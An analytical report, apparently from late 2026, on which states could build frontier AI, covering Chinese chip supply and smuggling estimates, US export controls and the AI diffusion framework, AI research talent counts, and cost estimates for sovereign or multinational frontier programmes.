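The main obstacle to making more Chinese AI chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. Controls on chipmaking equipment also raise the cost of producing chips in large numbers. Software is another problem. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, using Huawei chips delayed the training of the next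 model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

Huawei's Horinger data centre uses domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, made up of two older Ascend models, and cost $6.4 billion. That is enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months, if developers could use the chips as efficiently as Nvidia's. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, or about one megawatt for every 480 H100-equivalents. OpenAI got nearly 900 per megawatt at the end of 2025, though the two power figures may not cover the same equipment. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow by about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, in early 2028, while the world's total will probably more than double over the same period.

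### Smuggling

Smuggling has probably brought China more computing power than its legal purchases of H20s and H200s combined. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

One half of this estimate starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, while the two largest account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to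 have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

Epoch AI reduces these figures to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

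The other half of Epoch AI's estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each is likely to sell in a year. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the half based on diversion.

The two results are reassuringly close, but they rely on some of the same cases and news stories. Outside estimates are not fully independent either. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's dealer calculation follows the same think tank's method. All of these estimates indicate that smuggling was substantial and grew in 2025. None provides much information about 2026, when the breakup of several large operations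 may have reduced smuggling.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's best chips as long as the chips stayed in someone else's data centre abroad. BIS held that remote access was not an export, and this view covered rented computing power as well as software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that could not import the chips. It is unclear how much capacity Chinese companies rent, and the smuggling figures do not include it.

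A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 60 years on that many chips.

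A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres to run experiments or serve customers. Splitting a single training run across data centres would not avoid the threshold, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share work. Morrison Foerster explain that operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". The deadline is in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to say how much capacity Chinese developers will lose.

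### An official attempt to sort states into tiers

These controls are aimed mainly at China, but in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to sort all countries into tiers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exemptions by country. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others: ten members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies in this tier could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The existing near-ban remained for China, Russia and the other countries under arms embargoes.

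Everyone else went into a middle tier with quotas. BIS expressed these in TPP, which converts to H100s as follows.

| Middle-tier limit | H100s (approximate) |
|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| One country that gives the US security assurances | Up to 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 270,000 |
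| The same, 2027 | 320,000 |

BIS intended the country quota to allow any model short of the frontier. It set the larger company quotas about 12 months behind its estimate of the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. The country quota was well judged for its time, since a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 61,000 H100s to finish in nine months and the quota of 50,000 would have fallen just short. The company quotas would soon have been stricter than BIS intended. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than an approved company in the middle tier could have had in one country even in 2027.

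For the top tier, BIS required that a government have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and that the country have an ecosystem in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security interests it shared with the United States. These criteria test trust and alignment and measure little of a country's technical ability. New Zealand qualified, while India and Israel did not.

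Some placements look odd even as judgements of trust. Singapore's role as a trading hub might explain its exclusion from the top tier, but the exclusion of Switzerland and of Poland, a NATO member, is harder to explain. The framework also divided the European Union, leaving 17 members out of the top tier even though goods move freely across the bloc.

A middle-tier country could have hosted far more chips than its own companies could buy. Approved companies from the top tier could have placed up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. For Google, which had about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the limit would have been 350,000, seven times the basic country quota.

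The quotas never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. That rule replaced a ranking of the world's countries with something closer to a list of suspect destinations. It restored licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, which include the Gulf states and most of Central Asia, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Switzerland, Poland and India are again treated the same as Germany.

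In the five added countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, while a Malaysian company needs one. Under these rules, the number of chips in Malaysia could keep growing even as Malaysian companies struggle to buy them.

### Who depends on whom

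Almost every state except China would need US permission to build frontier AI if Washington chose to require it. The November rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so BIS could extend licensing to almost any country. A French company needs no licence for an H200 today only because Washington does not currently require one. That can change quickly, since new rules can take effect within days of filing, as the November rule did after three.

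A complete US cut-off would not stop China altogether, because it is the only state outside the United States with a large domestic chip designer. But the H20s and the median estimate of smuggled chips together come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, close to half of China's total at the end of 2025. Chinese developers would also lose access to the American chips they rent abroad.

The United States also depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. No American company makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and no other manufacturer could replace TSMC at short notice. Some evidence suggests that Washington takes this dependence seriously. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the December 2024 rules offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls of their own. Washington would have had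 less reason to offer incentives if it could have ordered foreign companies to comply. But the exemptions rewarded both countries for following US policy, so they do not show that either could defy it.

China is the clearest case of a supplier winning a concession. In 2025 it cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales to China was necessary to restore those supplies. The concession was modest because the chip was the H20.

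A US ally would find such a threat harder to carry out because ASML's machines contain American parts, TSMC's largest customers are American, and all four governments rely on the United States for some of their security. If Taiwan or South Korea stopped deliveries, Nvidia would run short within months. A Dutch embargo would take effect more slowly. It would mainly limit the building of new factories, and machines already installed would keep working for as long as their owners could maintain them. China would also come under pressure, as Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

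A state with strong leverage over the chip supply chain cannot necessarily build a frontier model. It can hold up the chain by withholding one indispensable part, but training a frontier model requires finished chips, electricity, money, researchers and a laboratory, all at once. The Netherlands could stop new lithography machines from reaching chip factories, but those machines can't be used to train a model. Taiwan comes closer because its factories make the world's best processors, and it could in principle seize several months' output. It would then need enough data centres to run the chips and a developer able to use them, and it would lose the customers whose designs it manufactures.

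A supplier is more likely to use its position to bargain for guaranteed chip deliveries or access to models. Either could make it more capable over several years. Until then, its leverage matters most for enforcing an agreement. A treaty that restricted chips, as Belfield proposes, would need the Netherlands to sign even though the Netherlands could not train a frontier model itself.

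## Researchers and engineers

Even if Taiwan kept the AI chips its factories make, it would need people who could train a frontier model on them. These people are harder to count than chips. Published figures for AI researchers or workers in the United States range from 14,000 to 488,000, and China, the United States or Switzerland can rank first, depending on the measure.

### Counting conference authors

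The best-known figures come from the author lists of NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, first compiled them for the 2019 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) recounts how MacroPolo sampled 675 authors and recorded where each had studied and was then working. Of these, 59 per cent worked in the United States, 11 per cent in China and 10 per cent in Europe. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found the United States still well ahead in 2022.

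Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the series in September 2026. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. It finds that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 per cent in 2022. (Sheehan and Zhuang give 28 and 42 per cent for 2022, which doesn't change the direction.)

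The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 40 per cent of authors with complete histories may differ from the rest. Carnegie ranks Peking University first, Tsinghua University second and South Korea's KAIST third, while Google, which led in 2022, is no longer in the top three. But KrASIA cites another count of the same conference that puts Tsinghua first and Google second.

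A more serious problem is that the leading companies publish little about how they train their best models. The NeurIPS data therefore omit an OpenAI engineer who works only on unpublished training methods but fully count a doctoral student with one accepted paper. This makes the data better evidence about the pool laboratories recruit from than about who works at them.

### Other measures and other rankings

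Broader counts vary widely. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from another company, Zeki, which counts people with visible AI output such as papers, datasets or models. Zeki's total for the United States is 220,520, nearly 16 times Digital Science's figure, but it does not cover China. BCG (2025), a consultancy, puts the whole American AI workforce at 488,000.

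| Measure | China | United States | Leader among other countries listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by workplace | 41% | 34% | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by first degree | 57% | 13% | – |
| Active researchers, Digital Science | 51,000 | 14,000 | – |
| Authors and inventors, Zeki | Not covered | 220,520 | India, 50,460 |
| Authors and inventors per 100,000 people, Zeki | Not covered | 65 | Switzerland, 110 |

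A country's position can vary widely between sources. South Korea ranks fourth as a workplace for NeurIPS authors, according to 이 (2026), in *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상*, but Zeki finds only 5,960 people there, fewer than in Brazil or Spain. India is second in Zeki's data, yet Carnegie has no Indian institution in its top 30. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, decline to combine workforce estimates into a single ranking because the sources define AI occupations differently, and that decision seems right.

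A laboratory needs a certain number of people regardless of the country's population. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors per inhabitant. Switzerland has 1.7 times as many per inhabitant as the United States, but the United States has 22 times as many in total.

Citation counts are supposed to reflect researchers' influence as well as their number, but comparisons depend heavily on whether one uses the mean or the median. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) compares DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model. The OpenAI group had a mean of about 4,400 citations each and the DeepSeek group about 1,060. The medians were much closer, at 338 and 249, because a few famous people raise OpenAI's mean. Citations also take time to accumulate. By June 2026 the median for a larger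 group of DeepSeek authors had risen to 681, partly because other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. Someone using citations to find capable teams would therefore have rated DeepSeek more highly after its breakthrough than before it.

### Birthplace, training and workplace

Kaiming He, whose work on very deep neural networks underlies most current AI models, is hard to assign to one country. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, then co-wrote his most famous paper while working for Microsoft in Beijing. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind. The NeurIPS studies would class him as Chinese by origin and American by workplace. They use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so someone born in China who went to college in California counts as American by origin.

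By this definition, 57 per cent of the 2025 authors came from China. Among those with a Chinese first degree, 69 per cent worked in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The equivalent figure is 89 per cent for the United States, 77 per cent for South Korea and 60 per cent for Europe.

Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These numbers match the difference between how many people in the sample work in each country and how many took their first degree there, so they cover moves over whole careers, not a single year's migration. Together with the retention rates, they imply that about two-thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degree abroad, compared with only 2 or 3 per cent in China.

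The United States is therefore much more exposed to a fall in immigration. The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, with most of the recent fall in the past year. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China's main success so far has been keeping its own graduates. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States.

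Researchers of Chinese origin who have settled in the United States seldom leave. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. But these counts don't reflect how important each researcher is. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3.

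### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek provides the best-studied evidence on whether a state can build strong models without sending people abroad for training. Zegart and Johnston, writing for Stanford's Hoover Institution, searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, for all 223 people credited on the company's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They found affiliations for 201. Of those, 111, or 55 per cent, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

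The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update adds two more papers, bringing the total to 356 people. The share with a wholly Chinese career hardly changed, at 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5 per cent). But only ten of the 31 people who appear on every paper had such a career, so foreign experience seems to be more common in the core of the team than in the rest of it.

The data contain errors in both directions. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells, so OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name, which would exaggerate the team's foreign ties. But someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing there would appear never to have left China.

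Even with these errors, a team that trains strong models can evidently draw most of its members from domestic universities. The study doesn't show that a team could do without foreign experience, because DeepSeek's team had some. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates in describing the team as "entirely educated in China". The result also doesn't transfer easily to smaller countries, since few have universities that could supply a hundred or more such people to one company.

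### How many people a laboratory needs

DeepSeek's V3 paper of December 2024 lists 197 contributors: 148 worked only in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, and 17 in business and compliance, while two had mixed roles. OpenAI credits 265 people for o1. One strong model therefore seems to take about 150 to 300 technical staff.

Author lists can leave people out. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors, but the company also named 53 people in annotation, compliance, business and design as non-authors. A laboratory also needs staff to maintain its current model while it prepares the next one. Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, reports 992 AI researchers at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba, though many of them presumably work on things other than frontier models. A reasonable guess is that a developer near the frontier needs several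 hundred to a thousand technical staff. The American leaders, with far more chips and customers, probably need more.

Many countries have that many people on paper. Three hundred would be 3 per cent of Zeki's total for Switzerland and less than 5 per cent of its total for Singapore. Even the United Arab Emirates, with 3,090, has ten times as many. But most of these people have never trained a large language model. Healthcare and computer vision are among the most common specialities in Zeki's data, and experience in either does little to prepare someone to run a job on 100,000 chips.

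### Practical knowledge of large training runs

The most important skill is keeping a training run going on a very large number of chips when hardware fails, and the people who have it are also the hardest to count. Suppose that a chip, together with its share of the memory and cabling, fails on average once every five years. A run on 1,000 chips would then have a failure about every 44 hours, which a small team could handle by hand. A run on 100,000 chips would have one about every 26 minutes.

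Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that a run can restart from the latest one after a failure. At one failure every 26 minutes, a team that saved a checkpoint only once an hour would lose most of its work. The team needs software that saves quickly, finds the broken part and carries on without it. Some faults are harder to notice, such as a chip that keeps running but returns slightly wrong numbers. The model's error can also jump for reasons unrelated to the hardware. The team then has to decide whether to wait, change the settings or go back to an earlier checkpoint, and a wrong decision can waste weeks of computing time.

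DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, which suggests that its team is very competent. But V3's full training took 2.8 million chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of what a run the size of Grok 4's would need, so this success does not guarantee success at that scale.

Newcomers can learn only part of this from publications. Developers released open-source training code for just four of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025. The rest is in companies' internal software and in the heads of their staff, so a new laboratory has to hire experienced people or learn through a series of ever larger training runs, for which it needs chips. An outside assessor can ask how large a team's largest completed run was, how long ago it took place and whether the people who did it are still there. DeepSeek has retained staff well, as the same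 31 people appear on all seven of its papers up to April 2026.

### Whether people are the binding constraint

Carnegie describes competition over models as essentially a competition for talent, and Brookings considers the conditions that produce talent more important than chips and subsidies. The Hoover Institution concludes from the DeepSeek study that chip controls may slow China but won't stop it, because its talent base is so strong.

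Sceptics reply that researchers go where they can find chips, pay and interesting work, so a country's talent largely results from its other advantages. A good deal of evidence supports this. Sheehan and Zhuang note that five or ten years ago, China had few places where researchers could work at the forefront of AI. Damien Ma, a co-author of the Carnegie study, links the rise in retention to pay and to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot (The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026)). If that is right, the companies came first and helped to keep researchers in China. Chips can't be the whole explanation, though, because more researchers stayed in China while its companies' share of the world's AI chips was falling. American visa restrictions probably account for some of the change.

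Good researchers can get more out of each chip, but they still need a lot of chips. DeepSeek, often cited as a counterexample, produced strong models with far fewer chips than its American rivals, but it still had many by most countries' standards. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that V3's true computing cost was closer to half a billion dollars than to the widely quoted $6 million, which covered only the final training run.

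I don't think the dispute has one answer for all states.

China has 41 per cent of NeurIPS authors but only about 10 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022, while the United States has 34 per cent of the authors and 72 per cent of the compute. The United States therefore has eight or nine times as much compute per author as China. China's binding constraint is clearly chips. A Gulf state with money and American export licences may instead have plenty of chips but few people who have run a large training job. It could hire such people from abroad, but it would keep them only as long as they wanted to stay.

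### AI systems that do research

All these counts rest on the assumption that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, under human supervision. If people led the other 74 per cent and worked no faster than before, the same staff could do about 35 per cent more work (1 ÷ 0.74). That would be a large gain, but Anthropic would still need most of its researchers.

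Other evidence supports this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. In another experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is close to the judgement that makes experienced staff valuable, but neither test involved keeping a very large training run going.

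The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. The number of researchers and engineers in a state would then be almost useless as a measure of its capability, and its chips would matter even more than they do now. Anthropic is working towards something like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing as putting AI that builds better AI at the core of its business plan.

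A state short of researchers might hope to make up for the shortage by renting an AI system that can do some of their work. It could also get some of that help by running open-weight models on its own chips. But the strongest systems belong to companies under another government's jurisdiction. A laboratory that had replaced half its researchers with Fable 5 would have had to stop much of its work when the June 2026 directive took effect.

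## The cost of a frontier programme and who can pay it

Published costs for frontier AI range from about $6 million to $500 billion. The low figure covers only the computing for DeepSeek V3's final training run. The high one is an estimate of what a group of democracies would need to spend over four years to build a frontier developer from scratch. Most of the difference comes from experiments, staff, data centres and the rising cost of keeping up, and a state has to pay for all of these if it wants more than one model.

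### What a programme has to pay for

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, costs would rise 33-fold at the 2024 estimate and 150-fold at the current one.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. A state that rents its chips could pay much more. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus. The deal covers the 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 and part of a second site. If it covered only Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about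 $5.70 an hour, so the true price is somewhat lower. At $5.70 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4's, which took 400 million chip-hours, would cost $2.3 billion.

Experiments add several times the cost of the final training run. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of spending on research computing, so a final run costing $1.1 billion implies roughly $5 billion to $11 billion of research computing. The leaders seem to spend well above that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If about half still goes to research and development, as it did in 2025, that is $25 billion. Either $1.1 billion is too low for a leading run in 2026, or final runs now take a smaller share of research computing.

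Staff cost less than computing, even at the salaries AI companies pay. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion. Computing for training took $4.1 billion and computing to serve users $2.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. At the much smaller MiniMax and Z.ai, computing also costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

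Frontier developers rent most of their computing, but a state that wants control over the data centres would probably have to pay for them itself. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion before running costs.

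The programme then has to keep up with the leading companies. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as all its costs for 2025. A state that spent $10 billion in its first year and tripled its spending each year would spend $270 billion in the fourth year and $400 billion over the four years. The leading companies may not be able to triple their spending for that long.

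### What companies and governments spend

Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026. Much of this is for AI, but *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) points out that some goes towards maintaining existing systems or securing leases and power for future sites.

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI spending depend heavily on what they include. Brookings cites Stanford's estimate that private AI investment in 2025 came to almost $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) summarises a broader comparison by the Rhodium Group, a US research firm. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than double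 the 2025 total, against about $800 billion for data centres in the United States, a ratio of about 6 to 1. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and 47 per cent in chips and servers.

Most other governments spend far less. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index the Center for a New American Security updated in August 2026, lists 185 sovereign AI projects. It covers projects that a government backs with material public investment and ties to national strategic interests. Infrastructure features in 59 per cent of the projects, models in 32 per cent and datasets in 9 per cent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

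These totals are a poor measure of what governments have spent. CNAS adds together announced plans, signals of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already paid out, because its source documents often don't distinguish between them. A government that has only announced a huge data centre can therefore rank above another that has built a large one.

Even a firm budget may be a poor guide to computing power. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which is already operating, has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. At the $43,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, 4,000 chips would cost $172 million, or about 5 per cent of the budget. Most of the rest presumably pays for other equipment, software and services for government departments. The whole budget would cover less than three months of Anthropic's rent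 for Colossus.

Many of these projects also depend on foreign companies. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, but a project without one may still depend on imported American chips.

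### Leicht's $500 billion project

Brookings argues that no coalition of middle powers can match American companies' spending, but that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change much either. Some researchers have therefore proposed pooling the money.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives the most detailed budget. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote it days after the June directive on Fable 5. The programme's founding members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The members' treasuries would pay most of the cost and own the resulting company, much as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus. Leicht's estimates add up as follows.

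| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Three million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Renting and taking over existing computers in the meantime | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
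| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht admits that the computing figures might be "off by a lot" but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. They are fairly consistent with Epoch AI's data-centre costs. The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which at $38 billion per gigawatt comes to between $190 billion and $228 billion. Leicht deliberately allows for a higher price because an inexperienced buyer would be entering a crowded market.

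The staff budget is less carefully worked out. It includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years at those salaries would cost only $3 billion to $4.8 billion. It also includes $40 billion for 3,000 other employees, or about $3.3 million each a year. Leicht's reason for such high pay is that the project would have to pay in cash because it could not offer shares in a company about to go public. Halving the staff budget would reduce the total by only 6 or 7 per cent.

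A larger problem is that Leicht based the computing budget on what one major American developer then planned to build, and those plans keep growing. Anthropic has since disclosed computing commitments of $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about three times Leicht's budget for chips and data centres, though the commitments may run for longer than four years. In an interview with the podcast host Reed, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, the cost had reached about $600 billion by the end of 2026.

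If all three million chips were B300s, they would equal about 7.5 million H100s, 50 per cent more than Google had at the end of 2025. But if the world's capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the total by the end of 2029, compared with SpaceXAI's share of about 3 per cent at the end of 2025. The project's share would be higher if it bought newer chips as they came out or if global growth slowed.

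Besides money, the project would need Nvidia's chips and, at first, American AI agents to write its code, and Washington could withhold both. Leicht would respond to a chip embargo by restricting exports of ASML's machines and other supplies that American companies need, but calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up most of the coalition's leverage. The budget covers only four years. By then the coalition might have a frontier model, but it would probably have to keep subsidising the company.

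### A cheaper plan and the critics

In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the infrastructure needed at tens of billions of dollars. They argue that training suits international cooperation because its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Ten countries can therefore split the cost of one training run instead of each paying for its own.

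Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can build on existing and planned public facilities. These include JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. They also assume that a well-chosen research strategy can make up for a smaller budget, citing DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral as evidence. To recruit staff, they would "call home" leading researchers, since 87 of the 100 most cited either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

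The estimates range from tens to hundreds of billions mainly because the blueprint covers the cost of a leading cluster, while Leicht estimates the cost of a whole company that competes for four years. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that members would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up. Their cluster costs also look out of date. They projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, a cluster of that size would need more than a gigawatt and cost more than $38 billion. If the gigafactories had 500,000 chips between them, all B300s, their combined computing power would equal that of about 1.25 million H100s, less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

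Leicht doubts that a better research strategy would be enough to reach the frontier, since the leaders' advantage in chips and researchers also helps them find new approaches. DeepSeek and Mistral are weak evidence that it would be enough, because Abecassis and colleagues themselves describe both companies' models as below the frontier.

The blogger guywj accepts the case for a coalition but proposes, in *The Future's Not Set*, that middle powers first pool their positions in the chip supply chain and bargain for access to American models. Washington could try to split off the members one by one, but it could do the same to Leicht's coalition. Successful bargaining would save $500 billion, and even a failed attempt would show the members, at little expense, whether they could stick together. guywj concedes that ASML's monopoly has so far given the Netherlands almost no leverage. No one has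 tested whether several such positions would give more leverage together.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* instead proposes a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. Leicht sees little strategic value in such a model, because it won't be good enough if the United States restricts access to the best systems, and countries can import those systems if it doesn't.

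That leaves out the cases in between. The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and a decent fallback would have helped many of the organisations that lost access. For a state worried mainly about short interruptions, a follower programme is much better value than a frontier one. Leicht's argument applies to a state that expects to lose access for years in an area where the best model matters, such as cyber defence.

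### The bill for individual states

Spread evenly over four years, Leicht's $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year. The table compares that with rounded International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP in 2025 and Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates of military spending in 2024.

| State | GDP ($ trillion) | $125 billion as a share of GDP | Military spending ($ billion) | $125 billion as a multiple of military spending |
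|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.0 | 2.5% | 88 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 2.9% | 55 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.1% | 82 | 1.5 |
| France | 3.4 | 3.7% | 65 | 1.9 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 5.4% | 29 | 4.3 |
| All five | 19.0 | 0.7% | 319 | 0.4 |

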